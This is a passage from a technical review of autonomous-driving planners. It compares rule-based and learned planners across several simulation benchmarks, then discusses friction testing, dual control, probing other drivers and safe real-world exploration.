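PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenes, although it never reached the lane it needed. A car stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, but in the lane-change scenes the share of required lane changes completed is only one part of a weighted average, so a car that stays in its lane and drives smoothly keeps most of its points. IDM with MOBIL completed some lane changes but scored lower, because each collision reduced its score for that scene to zero.

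More than half of PDM-Closed's total score came from lane-change scenes in which it never changed lanes. On the other 50 scenes it still led, with a score of 30, but the learned PDM-Open came second with 23, well ahead of plain IDM. The gap between rules and learning on interPlan therefore partly results from how the benchmark scores a missed turn. There is a good case for this scoring, since missing a turn costs a few minutes, while forcing a lane change may injure someone. But it also allows a planner to lead the table without attempting the manoeuvre that a scene was designed to test.

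The rule-based planners scored nothing in the accident scenes, which were probably the least familiar in the set. Only DTPP scored in them, and in one it changed lanes before it reached the crashed vehicles.

With only ten scenes of each kind, chance affects the scores a great deal. IDM with MOBIL scored 71 in light traffic, 21 in medium traffic and 70 in heavy traffic. Medium traffic is unlikely to be harder than heavy traffic, so the 21 is probably due to a few scenes that happened to be hard.

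### BehaviorBench

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which introduced BehaviorBench in May 2026, used two much larger sets, both drawn from Waymo's published recordings. One contains 1,000 scenes picked at random. The other contains the 1,000 most interactive scenes, chosen with a formula that counts crossing paths, nearby vehicles, near misses and changes of speed or steering. Each planner drove every scene in eight kinds of traffic, and its score in a scene was

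$$100 \times C \times R \times G \times (0.2\,q_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,q_{\text{lane}} + 0.3\,q_{\text{centre}})$$

where $C$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, $R$ is 1 if it stays on the road and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0. A car that waits behind the delivery van until time runs out scores zero here, exactly like a car that hits it. interPlan's lane-change scenes would have given the waiting car most of its points.

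The table shows four of the eight kinds of traffic. SMART is an imitation policy trained on the recordings.

| Scenes | Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | PDM-Closed | 24 | 29 | 30 | 21 |
| Interactive | Self-play policy | 47 | 60 | 49 | 39 |
| Interactive | SMART | 28 | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Random | PDM-Closed | 64 | 67 | 61 | 57 |
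| Random | Self-play policy | 59 | 64 | 56 | 53 |
| Random | SMART | 48 | 48 | 46 | 50 |

The self-play policy beat PDM-Closed on the interactive scenes in all eight kinds of traffic, usually by a large margin, and lost to it on the random scenes in all eight, usually by a few points. The ranking therefore depended on the choice of scenes. The formula that picked the interactive scenes halves a scene's rating unless reaching the goal requires a turn or a lane change. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so this selection put it at a disadvantage. City driving does require lane changes, so the self-play policy's lead on the interactive scenes is a real advantage, though it comes partly from a feature that this one planner lacks.

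The same paper trained a self-play policy on nuPlan's maps and tested it on the two older benchmarks. On Val14 it scored 67, compared with 92 for PDM-Closed, mostly because it drove uncomfortably and left too little time to collision. On interPlan it scored 42.1 and PDM-Closed 41.7, which is a tie, since a single interPlan scene is worth up to 1.25 points. The self-play policy covered far more of each route than PDM-Closed, but it scored 11 for comfort, compared with 94, and often drove against the traffic.

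### Overfitting to training opponents

On the interactive scenes, the self-play policy almost never caused a collision when copies of itself drove the other vehicles. In IDM traffic, its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher, a difference that its scores only partly reflect. The rate in IDM traffic showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps of training, and a more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

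The policy had overfitted to its opponents: it had learned habits that work only with the drivers it trained against. Suppose, for example, that during training the car in the destination lane always slows down when another car starts to edge across. The policy learns that edging across is safe, which is true with those drivers. But an IDM vehicle responds only to what is ahead in its own lane, and Hallgarten and colleagues found that it ignores a car alongside even when the two lanes are about to join. When the policy edges across, the IDM vehicle keeps its speed and they collide. This example is an inference from how the two kinds of driver work, but it matches the self-play conventions that Sisask and colleagues observed at junctions in Tartu.

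Written rules can fail in the same way. For example, a car using MOBIL can pull out in front of a driver who does not brake. An engineer can find and change MOBIL's assumption that the driver will brake, but a self-play policy's assumptions are much harder to find.

Despite these collisions, the self-play policy scored about twice as high as PDM-Closed in interactive IDM traffic because it reached its goal much more often. Whether it copes better depends on how much weight a crash gets relative to an arrival. The benchmark's formula weights them equally, but most passengers would give a crash more weight.

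### Roadworks filmed by dashcams

interPlan's construction zones came from researchers placing cones in recorded scenes. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, used real ones. They started with dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities and worked out the camera car's path by matching the footage to Google Street View images whose positions were known. They then placed the vehicles, cones and barriers in three dimensions and loaded everything into nuPlan with a public map. To check a scene, they replayed the human's own drive and kept the scene only if that drive scored above 90. This left 2,201 of 4,244 scenes.

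At many roadworks, cones direct traffic out of its normal lane. Ghosh and colleagues therefore counted only the lanes along the human driver's route as drivable, so a car that followed its usual lane into the closed section lost points. All the planners had been trained on or designed for ordinary nuPlan traffic.

| Planner | Type | Score, replayed traffic | Scenes with a collision (%) | Score, IDM traffic | Score, moving traffic removed |
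|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 18 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24 | 52 | 31 | 32 |
| Pluto, learned part only | Learned | 33 | 11 | 40 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53 | 2 | 54 | 56 |

Rule-based planning scored 20 to 35 points higher than the purely learned planners in replayed traffic, and 13 to 36 points higher in IDM traffic. Pluto's full version, which adds a rule-based safety check, scored slightly higher than PDM-Closed. Removing every moving vehicle and pedestrian hardly changed most scores (last column), so the planners were struggling with the layout of the cones and barriers. Diffusion Planner still collided with stationary objects in 36% of these scenes.

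This is the best evidence so far that rules can generalise better to a real and unusual kind of scene. Among the learned planners, PlanTF lost points for making little progress, Diffusion Planner for crashing often, and Pluto's learned part for driving uncomfortably. PDM-Closed was safe but very cautious. It also left the permitted lanes in 27% of scenes, more often than two of the three learned planners, because it follows the centre of its lane and cannot make the lane changes that the cones require. Counting every mapped lane as drivable cut its lead over Pluto's learned part from 20 points to 14.

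The learned planners' training data probably included few roadworks, but developers can add more. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on roadworks from a single city, its driving improved across all 17 cities, and training on scenes from ten cities produced most of the available gain. Even when trained on all 17, PlanTF only matched Diffusion Planner, which had not trained on any of these dashcam scenes and scored less than half as much as PDM-Closed.

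The check on the scenes may have removed some of the strangest ones. A driver who follows a flagger's signals into the oncoming lane is driving correctly, but nuPlan's formula deducts points for it, and scenes that score below 90 are excluded. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes such a test conservative.

### CaRL and DriveZero

The learned planners in the 2023 tests had trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning has since removed the rules' lead on Val14.

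Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, blamed complicated rewards for much of the earlier weakness of reinforcement learning in driving. One popular reward pays the car at each moment for travelling at the speed that a simple rule recommends, which is zero at a red light. Some policies trained on it learned to wait through the green light, because another red one would soon follow and pay them for standing still. CaRL replaces this with

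$$r_t = \Delta_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, each $p_{t,i}$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that cuts the reward for faults such as speeding, and $T$ is a deduction for a collision or for running a red light. A serious fault also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever the rest of the route would have earned. There are only 100 points of route to collect, and waiting at a light earns none of them.

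Jaeger and colleagues report that their learned planner, CaRL, scored 90.6 on Val14 in IDM traffic and 91.3 in replayed traffic, the best for a learned planner at the time and a point or two below PDM-Closed. A later comparison table lists CaRL at 93.1 and 93.9, which would put it ahead, so the ranking depends on which figures one uses. On a set of 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, CaRL scored 64 and the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73. PDM-Lite receives the type of each upcoming hazard from the simulator and has a special rule for each type, so its lead is not evidence that rules handle unexpected hazards.

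The table with the higher CaRL figures comes from *DriveZero*, a technical report Xiaomi EV published in September 2026. Its driving policy, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning in simulations that started from about 920,000 recorded nuPlan scenes. In each pair of scores below, the first is for replayed traffic and the second is for IDM traffic.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-random | Test14-hard |
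|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 / 92.1 | 90.1 / 91.6 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| DriveRL | 95.2 / 94.3 | 94.5 / 95.0 | 90.0 / 89.2 |
| Recorded human drive | 93.5 / 80.3 | 94.0 / 75.9 | 86.0 / 68.8 |

DriveRL beats PDM-Closed on all six tests, which overturns the 2023 ranking on ordinary nuPlan traffic. The gap is largest on Test14-hard, but that test exaggerates the difference because its scenes were selected from those where PDM-Closed had performed worst.

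These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar traffic, because half of DriveRL's training worlds contained replayed traffic and the other half IDM traffic, the same two kinds that appear in the tests. When Xiaomi's team let the policy drive some of the other vehicles too (self-play), the nuPlan scores barely improved, which the team attributes to the benchmark's IDM traffic. The team used self-play to train the policy for its own test cars, because neither replayed nor rule-based traffic responds as real drivers do. It did not test DriveRL on interPlan, BehaviorBench or the dashcam roadworks, where the policy's ability to change lanes might help it most.

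Gigaflow is better evidence that a learned policy can transfer. *DriveZero* reports that it scored 93.8 on Val14 in IDM traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed, although it had not trained on nuPlan's maps or traffic. The self-play policy from BehaviorBench scored 67 on the same test. Gigaflow trained for longer and with a fuller reward, which explains part of the difference. It also trained among drivers with varied priorities, which probably kept it from relying on any one habit. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* likewise describes such variety as a promising remedy for overfitting, though one that requires a lot of computation.

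### Test traffic and scoring formulas

IDM drives most of the reactive traffic in these tests, and it imitates human drivers poorly. On Val14, recorded human drives score 94 among the traffic the human actually met and 80 among IDM vehicles. A replayed drive cannot adjust to traffic that behaves differently, so scoring "better than the human" in IDM traffic means only scoring better than a recording.

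Researchers have begun to replace IDM with learned traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes nuPlan tests in which a version of SMART, retrained on nuPlan's recordings, controls the other vehicles. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to control the vehicles most likely to interact with the car and replays the rest. On Test14-hard, this change lowered PDM-Closed's score from 75 to 67 and raised the learned Diffusion Planner's from 69 to 76, reversing their ranking.

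This suggests that IDM traffic inflates the score of PDM-Closed, which is built from IDM. But the new traffic may inflate Diffusion Planner's score for the same reason, since a similar kind of model drives both. In BehaviorBench, replacing IDM traffic with SMART left PDM-Closed ahead of the self-play policy on random scenes and behind it on interactive ones. The type of traffic can change which planner scores higher in a close comparison, but the type of scene has mattered more.

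Planners can also score higher when they are designed around the scoring formula. Dauner and colleagues say that the function PDM-Closed uses to choose among its plans closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, so it tends to pick the plan that would score highest. *MDG* (2025) puts an asterisk beside PDM-Closed's results for this reason. CaRL and DriveRL deserve one too. Jaeger and colleagues designed CaRL's reward so that the best possible policy would also get the best possible test score, and DriveRL's reward includes comfort, speed and time to collision, which all count toward the nuPlan score. The imitation planners of 2023 did not have this advantage, which may explain some of their deficit.

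### Perfect information and few kilometres

Nearly all these tests give the planner exact object positions and a correct map. No group in these comparisons ran PDM-Closed on real camera output, so nobody knows how far its score would fall. Xiaomi's team trained a camera-only policy to copy DriveRL. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from real recordings in which other traffic doesn't react to the car, the camera policy scored 94.8, compared with 89.1 for PDM-Closed with perfect information. On a harder version that shifts the car away from its recorded position, PDM-Closed scored 56.6 and the camera policy 51.5, or 57.1 after extra training on simulated scenes. Learned policies can therefore compete with rules without perfect perception, at least on short plans.

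The tests are also short. Val14's 1,118 scenes amount to less than five hours of driving. PDM-Closed scores 97.9 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which implies roughly two collisions per hundred scenes, or about five an hour. Some of these are faults in the simulation, but even a perfect score over five hours would be almost no evidence about events that happen once in 100,000 km.

PDM-Closed has another advantage that it would not have on a real road. It simulates its plans with the same controller, vehicle formula and parameters as nuPlan, so its prediction of its own car's movement is essentially exact. That formula, which BehaviorBench also uses, calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle and has no term for tyre grip. Neither simulator can therefore reproduce a patch of ice, and no planner in these tests had to cope with brakes that stopped working as expected.

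## What can a driving system learn only by experimenting?

A car experiments when it chooses an action partly for the information that the result will give. Boss did so when it reversed for another view of an obstruction. A car learns most of what it needs to know by passive observation, without changing what it does, from sources such as camera images and records of its own routine braking. Experimenting matters when ordinary driving does not distinguish between two possibilities and the right action depends on which is true. Tyre grip is a simpler case of this than causal confusion, where recordings alone could not show whether an indicator light caused the braking.

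### The same braking on two surfaces

The maximum friction coefficient $\mu$ is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the weight it carries. With all its tyres at that limit, a car on a level road brakes at $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s², and from speed $v$ it stops in

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

A car braking from 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 25 metres to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.8, as on dry asphalt, and about 68 metres at 0.3, as on hard snow.

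Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a winter night with 40 metres of visibility, and the road surface could be either good or slippery. The car slows for a bend at 1.5 m/s², which uses 19% of the available grip on the good surface and 51% on the slippery one. Its speed falls in exactly the same way on both, so repeating this gentle braking a thousand times would not reveal which surface it is on.

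Now the car brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. On the good surface it loses 2 m/s. The slippery surface can supply only 2.9 m/s², so the car loses at most 1.2 m/s and its wheels start to lock. At 5 m/s², the car would stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres, which is as far as it can see. The test therefore shows whether the car can stop within that distance, though not how much harder it could brake.

### What the test is worth

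Slowing to 15 m/s would also solve the problem, because the car could then stop in 38 metres on the slippery surface. This would add 33 seconds over the next 2 km, a loss we can call 1 unit. Suppose a collision is a loss of 100,000 units, and the chance of meeting something in the lane that requires a full stop is 1 in 5,000. Keeping to 20 m/s then has an expected loss of zero on the good surface and 20 units on the slippery one. The test itself causes a loss of 0.05 units in discomfort and tyre wear. With a car close behind, it also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a rear-end collision, which adds an expected loss of 1 unit.

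| Choice | Cost if grip is good | Cost if slippery | Expected cost at a 10% chance of slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to 20 m/s | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Slow to 15 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test, then choose | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Test with a close follower, then choose | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.15 |

Without the test, the best choice is to slow down, at a loss of 1. If the car could identify the surface without any loss, it would slow down only on the slippery one, and its expected loss would be 0.1. The difference of 0.9 is the value of the information, so the test is worth making if the expected loss from testing is less than 0.9. That is true on an empty road but not with the follower behind, so in that case the car should slow down without testing. With a follower, the test is worth making only if the rear-end risk is below about 1 in 118,000.

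These numbers are invented, but the way the answer depends on them is general. On an empty road, the test is worthwhile only if the chance of a slippery surface is between about 0.3% and 95%. On a warm, dry afternoon or in deep snow, the result would almost never change the car's speed. The test is also less valuable if ice is patchy. If the car happens to brake on a clear patch on 5% of slippery roads, the expected loss from testing rises from 0.15 to about 0.25. *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) points out that probing also becomes less valuable as the time left to use the knowledge shrinks. If the doubtful stretch is only 100 metres long, the loss is 0.05 units from slowing down and 0.055 from testing.

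### What gentle driving reveals about grip

In gentle driving, the car's deceleration is uninformative, as the example assumed, but its wheels do give some information. A tyre pushing the car along turns slightly faster than the road passes beneath it, and engineers call the relative difference slip. Andrieux, Lengellé and colleagues, some of them at Renault, put it at a few thousandths in normal driving. At 20 m/s, a slip of 0.3% is a difference of 6 centimetres per second.

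Gustafsson (1996), in *Slip-Based Tire-Road Friction Estimation*, measured slip in a Volvo that covered more than 15,000 km. Traction force rose slightly more steeply with slip on asphalt than on snow or ice, whereas classical tyre theory predicted the same slope on every surface while force and slip were small. With one winter tyre, a threshold slope of 30 separated asphalt from snow and ice, and the prototype gave a warning during ordinary driving on a motorway covered in invisible ice. A car can therefore learn something about grip without braking hard, although this method works while the engine is pulling and not while the car is braking.

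However, it is an unreliable guide to stopping distance. Other tyres needed thresholds of about 45, and losing half a bar of pressure in a driven tyre lowered the slope by 20%. *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* cites measurements by Uchanski in which surfaces with similar slopes had very different maximum friction. In *Slip slope change detection based on active drive force excitation*, Fichtinger, Edelmann and colleagues (2023) conclude that the slope alone does not reliably estimate maximum friction, but that a sudden drop in the slope is a good sign that grip has fallen. They also cite Albinsson and colleagues, who found that a reliable estimate requires using about 60% of the maximum. In the example, gentle braking on the good surface uses 19% and the test uses 64%.

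Even the slope is hard to measure if the driver holds a steady speed. Gustafsson fitted the line

$$s = \frac{f}{k} + \delta$$

where $s$ is the slip, $f$ the traction force divided by the load on the wheel, $k$ the slope, and $\delta$ an offset caused mainly by small differences in wheel size. When $f$ never changes, all the measurements fall on one point, and a line of any slope can pass through it. With the winter tyre on the same asphalt road, ten drives with varying speed gave slopes averaging 33.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Steady drives at 70 km/h averaged 39.9, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The error is in the dangerous direction, because a steeper slope suggests better grip.

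Control engineers call the missing variation persistent excitation. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, state the condition as

$$\int_t^{t+T} \mathcal{F}(\tau)^\top \mathcal{F}(\tau)\, d\tau \;\ge\; c\,I \quad \text{for every } t$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the matrix that multiplies the unknown parameters in the model, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $T$ and $c$ are positive constants. In Gustafsson's line the unknowns are $1/k$ and $\delta$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is essentially the pair $(f, 1)$. If $f$ is constant, changes in the two unknowns are indistinguishable in the data, so the condition fails however long the car drives. The condition must hold for every $t$ because the parameters can change. One burst of varied driving can be enough to identify parameters that never change, but a road can go from asphalt to ice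 within a metre, and the old measurements then describe a different surface.

Fichtinger and colleagues deliberately varied the force at each axle of an electric car with a motor on each axle. In an eight-second cycle, they added up to about 500 newtons at one axle while subtracting the same amount from the other, so the total force and the car's acceleration stayed the same. In recordings from a snow-covered frozen lake and a dry road, the car detected changes of surface quickly with the cycle running and failed to detect them without it. A skilled driver on a straight road did not feel the cycle. Because the car doesn't slow down, the experiment is no more dangerous when another vehicle is following closely. It can detect a change in grip, but not whether the car can stop in 40 metres.

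Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop*, used the same idea to measure the tyres' maximum friction. In their simulation, passive estimation found the friction the tyres were using at each moment but not the maximum they could reach. To find that maximum, their controller drove the rear tyres to their limit while the front tyres compensated, so the car still roughly followed the driver's pedals. In one test this took half a second, plus 2 seconds to phase the manoeuvre in and out. On snow, the estimated maximum friction coefficient was 0.284, and the true value was 0.3.

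The controller runs the test only if it predicts that the test will reduce the uncertainty, the front tyres have enough grip to compensate, and the car is below the speed at which it could start to oversteer. These conditions sometimes block the test when the information would be most useful. When the simulated road changed from snow to wet, the controller signalled the need for a test, but too little tyre force was available to run one, and the estimate stayed uncertain until the driver demanded less force. The simulation also left out sideways motion, which is a serious omission because the method uses up all the grip at the rear wheels.

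### Feldbaum's dual control

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum formulated this problem in general terms in a series of papers beginning in 1960. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) summarises his observation that the best controller for an uncertain system tends both to regulate and to experiment. Feldbaum called this dual control. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), it differs from ordinary adaptive control by considering future observations as well as past ones.

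That difference decides whether the car ever makes the test. Let $x$ be the state of the car and $b$ its belief, here a 10% probability that the road is slippery. The lowest expected cost from now on is

$$V(x, b) = \min_u \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,u) + V(x', b')\big]$$

where $u$ is the action, $c$ its immediate cost, and $x'$ and $b'$ the next state and belief. Gentle braking leaves $b'$ at 10%, and the best remaining cost is 1. The hard brake moves $b'$ to 0 or 100%, after which the best remaining cost is 0 or 1, or 0.1 on average. A controller that holds its belief fixed while planning ahead calculates that the hard brake costs 0.05 and improves nothing. It never runs the test, even if it would interpret the result perfectly.

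Solving the equation exactly requires no separate instruction to explore, because the solution includes a test whenever one is worthwhile. But the planner has to consider every belief it could reach. With three possible actions and two possible observations at each step, 20 steps produce more than 3 quadrillion branches. Sehr and Bitmead (2017), in *Tractable Dual Optimal Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, note that the usual simplifications make the problem solvable but lose the optimal probing. Feldbaum recognized the difficulty himself, and in the last paper of his series, from 1963, he called approximate methods the most important problem for the immediate future (quoted in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

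One common approximation adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty. Naveed and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on the size of the bonus and that the controller may keep exploring when more knowledge no longer helps. For example, on a street with a 30 km/h limit, the car can stop in 12 metres even at a friction of 0.3, so testing the surface would reduce its uncertainty without changing how it drives. In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) avoid much of this unnecessary exploration by including the predicted worst-case cost in the controller's objective, so that it explores mainly the unknowns that affect performance.

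Reinforcement learning researchers call the same conflict the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In the training described earlier, though, a policy explores in simulation to improve its later driving, while the car in this example needs to find out about the road it is on. A policy with a memory of its recent actions could learn to test its brakes if the simulator varied the grip and hid the value, but it would need practice on surfaces where grip affects how it should drive. The Tartu policies never trained below a friction of 0.7, so they would have learned almost nothing from such a test. Engineers can also write the test as a rule, as Fichtinger and colleagues did with their eight-second cycle, so both approaches can include experiments.

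### Testing another driver

A car merging into traffic faces a similar uncertainty about people. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* argues that planners which treat human-driven vehicles as moving obstacles become defensive, because they don't account for how their own actions change what other drivers do. This influence also allows a driving system to experiment by acting and observing how other drivers respond.

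In the method of Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, the car holds a belief $b$ about whether the other driver is attentive or distracted, and plans to maximise

$$H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50:50. The second part rewards ordinary good driving, including avoiding collisions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

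Suppose the car is waiting at a junction and its software assigns a 50% probability to the other driver being attentive and 50% to the driver being distracted. If the car edges forward, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The estimated probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 82% if the other car slows and falls to 11% if it doesn't. If the car stays where it is, an attentive driver might slow with probability 0.3 and a distracted one with probability 0.2, so the estimate rises only to 60% or falls only to 47%. With these invented figures, edging forward removes 0.40 bits of uncertainty on average, and waiting removes 0.01.

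The planner in the study probed other drivers in ways nobody had scripted. It edged into a junction, nudged towards another car's lane, and braked lightly in front of a following car. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against it in a two-dimensional simulator with a wheel and pedals, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Averaged over the probing car and a passive one, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were significantly closer to the truth than the passive car's in both conditions. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted, returning to its lane or reversing out of the junction. The result shows that probing can work on real people, but a test with eight young drivers in a simulator, where they could not be hurt, gives little evidence of how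 often it would work on a road.

Later work also shows that, as with the close follower, whether a probe is worth making depends on the situation. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), exploring saved time with almost no near-misses when the robot car had space or was moving slowly. When it was close to the other car and moving fast, a version that chose for itself when to explore had significantly more near-misses than one with extra guidance, which waited for the human to cross. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports better results from probing than from passive learning, in simulation and with a human model that does not change during the encounter.

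That assumption is the weakest part of the method, because probing can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes. A driver who would have left a gap may close it out of irritation, and the car then mistakenly classifies them as aggressive. The car can also misread an attentive driver who keeps going because they have priority. In a merging example from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the first probe wrongly made "aggressive" look more likely, and the estimate moved back towards "neutral" only after the driver changed speed.

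*Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models lane changes as two-way communication, in which a car's movement affects what the other driver believes about it. If a car edges forward only to test the other driver's reaction, that driver may stop to let it through. If thousands of robotaxis edge forward and then retreat, local drivers will probably learn to ignore them, and the probe will stop being informative. An indicator light is often the better first move, since it signals that the car needs a gap without taking up any of it. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, so it remains unclear how much probing drivers would tolerate.

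### When a car can do without the test

Robust control avoids the experiment by choosing actions that are safe for every value of the unknown quantity within fixed limits. If the car assumes a friction coefficient of 0.3 everywhere, it drives at 15 m/s and needs no test. This is sensible when caution has little downside, as on a short stretch of doubtful road or when another car is following closely. Over 100 km, however, driving at 15 m/s instead of 20 m/s adds 28 minutes. The method also depends on the true value falling within the limits. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car would need 115 metres to stop from 15 m/s.

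A robust controller can also learn passively. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) presents a controller that updates its friction estimate while driving and replans with the new value. A monitor guards against learning from data that do not fit the model, and a gradual reset lowers the estimate of what the tyres can do. In simulation, the car tracked its path accurately despite large uncertainty about friction. However, the planner aims for the fastest feasible drive, which probably loads the tyres enough to provide good data, and a robotaxi cruising at a steady speed would not get the same benefit.

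Weather data and cameras make a test unnecessary when they show that the road is almost certainly slippery or almost certainly not. They are less useful when the probability is in between. Sullivan and colleagues cite measurements of maximum friction on wet roads ranging from 0.3 to 0.9, which correspond to stopping distances of 68 to 23 metres from 20 m/s. So even a perfectly accurate "wet" label from a camera is not enough to determine whether 20 m/s is safe.

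Another car may already have done the experiment. Fichtinger and colleagues mention sharing friction estimates between vehicles or through the cloud. If one car has just braked hard for a red light, the cars behind can use its estimate without braking to test the road themselves. Sharing works best on busy roads and for conditions that change slowly. The estimate is less useful to a car with worn tyres, or an hour later when the road has frozen. Fleet records can show how often drivers yield at a particular junction, which is enough for many decisions, but they can't show whether the driver now approaching has seen the car.

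### Choosing which driving to learn from

A learning system can also be selective about its training data, for example by asking for help where its knowledge is weakest. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, criticise the usual cycle of passive data collection and retraining for leaving this out. Their system, SAGE, predicts what will happen over the next few moments and computes

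$$F = \beta\,\hat c + (1 - \beta)\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat\sigma$ the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\beta$ a weight between 0 and 1. When $F$ exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, which may be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been poor. With $\beta = 0.5$, a predicted risk of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6, $F$ is 0.4. The policy might keep control on a familiar road, where the threshold is 0.7, and hand over on a strange one, where it has dropped to 0.34.

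SAGE then trains the policy on the expert's driving, which gives it examples of the situations it handled worst. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and tests on recorded Waymo scenes, and they also tried the method on a small mobile robot. Like the ensemble tested on CARNOVEL, SAGE will not request help when it is confidently wrong. The takeovers show what an expert did in a difficult scene, but unlike the brake test, they don't show whether the policy's own plan would have worked, because that plan never ran.

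## Can a real vehicle experiment without endangering people?

In a simulator, a driving policy learns how close it can pass to a parked van partly by hitting it. A real car has to learn this without collisions, but finding the minimum safe distance seems to require driving close to the van.

Researchers often state this as a budget. The policy maximises its expected reward, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total safety cost}] \le d$$

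where the cost might be 1 for each collision and $d$ is the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, want the limit to hold during training as well as afterwards. Their algorithm departs less from the policy's usual action as the predicted cost approaches $d$. But the prediction comes from the experience that the policy is still gathering, and they acknowledge that early in training, when data are scarce, the algorithm does not control the cost effectively. They tested it in simulation, where that does no harm. The limit is also an average, so a $d$ of 0.01 collisions per drive allows ten collisions in a thousand drives.

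In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) made crashes harmless by using a one-tenth-scale car on indoor tracks walled with duct hose. The car practised at up to 3 metres per second, and a hand-designed controller backed it off the wall after each collision. Standard training treats a collision as the end of the drive and ignores any reward the car could earn afterwards, whereas ReBound treats it as a delay. On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average, which at a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of later reward by about a third, on top of a penalty for the impact. On a real 13-metre loop, the car averaged 2.0 metres per second, compared with 1.4 for standard training, though the team trained each version only once. Treating a collision as a short delay is accurate for a small car among hoses but would be disastrous on a street.

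On a full-size car, something other than the learning policy has to detect danger first. This can be a person, a trusted controller or a formula that limits what the policy may do.

### A person who takes over

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which a two-seat electric Renault Twizy drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver, whose takeovers served as the training signal. The trial dates from Wayve's early days and is now mainly of historical interest.

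1. The policy received a camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed.
2. The software added random noise to both, so that the car tried actions slightly different from those the policy preferred.
3. The reward was the car's forward speed, so the total grew with the distance covered.
4. The attempt ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h.
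5. The driver put the car back in the centre of the lane while the on-board computer updated the policy.

The best version drove the whole 250 metres after 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes and included less than 200 metres of practice driving. A car that only drove straight needed a takeover every 23 metres. The noise had to suit both the algorithm and the driver, because larger random swings cover more possibilities but are harder for the driver to anticipate.

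Kendall and colleagues pointed out that the training signal weakens as the car improves. A car that needs a takeover every 23 metres receives more than 40 corrections per kilometre, while one that needs a takeover every 10,000 km receives almost none.

The system in *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns more from each takeover by storing both the human's action and the one the policy proposed. It trains a critic, with no hand-written reward, to value the human's action at 1 and the policy's at −1. Further training spreads these values to moments without a takeover, so actions that tend to lead to a takeover also lose value.

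Researchers trained an unmanned ground vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University in China, among ordinary pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten a second, or nearly three hours, although their paper says about two. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps, when the vehicle moved almost at random, and then became rarer. They rose sharply at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more pedestrians, cyclists and traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its training route unaided. It also drove a new route, where it passed an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction.

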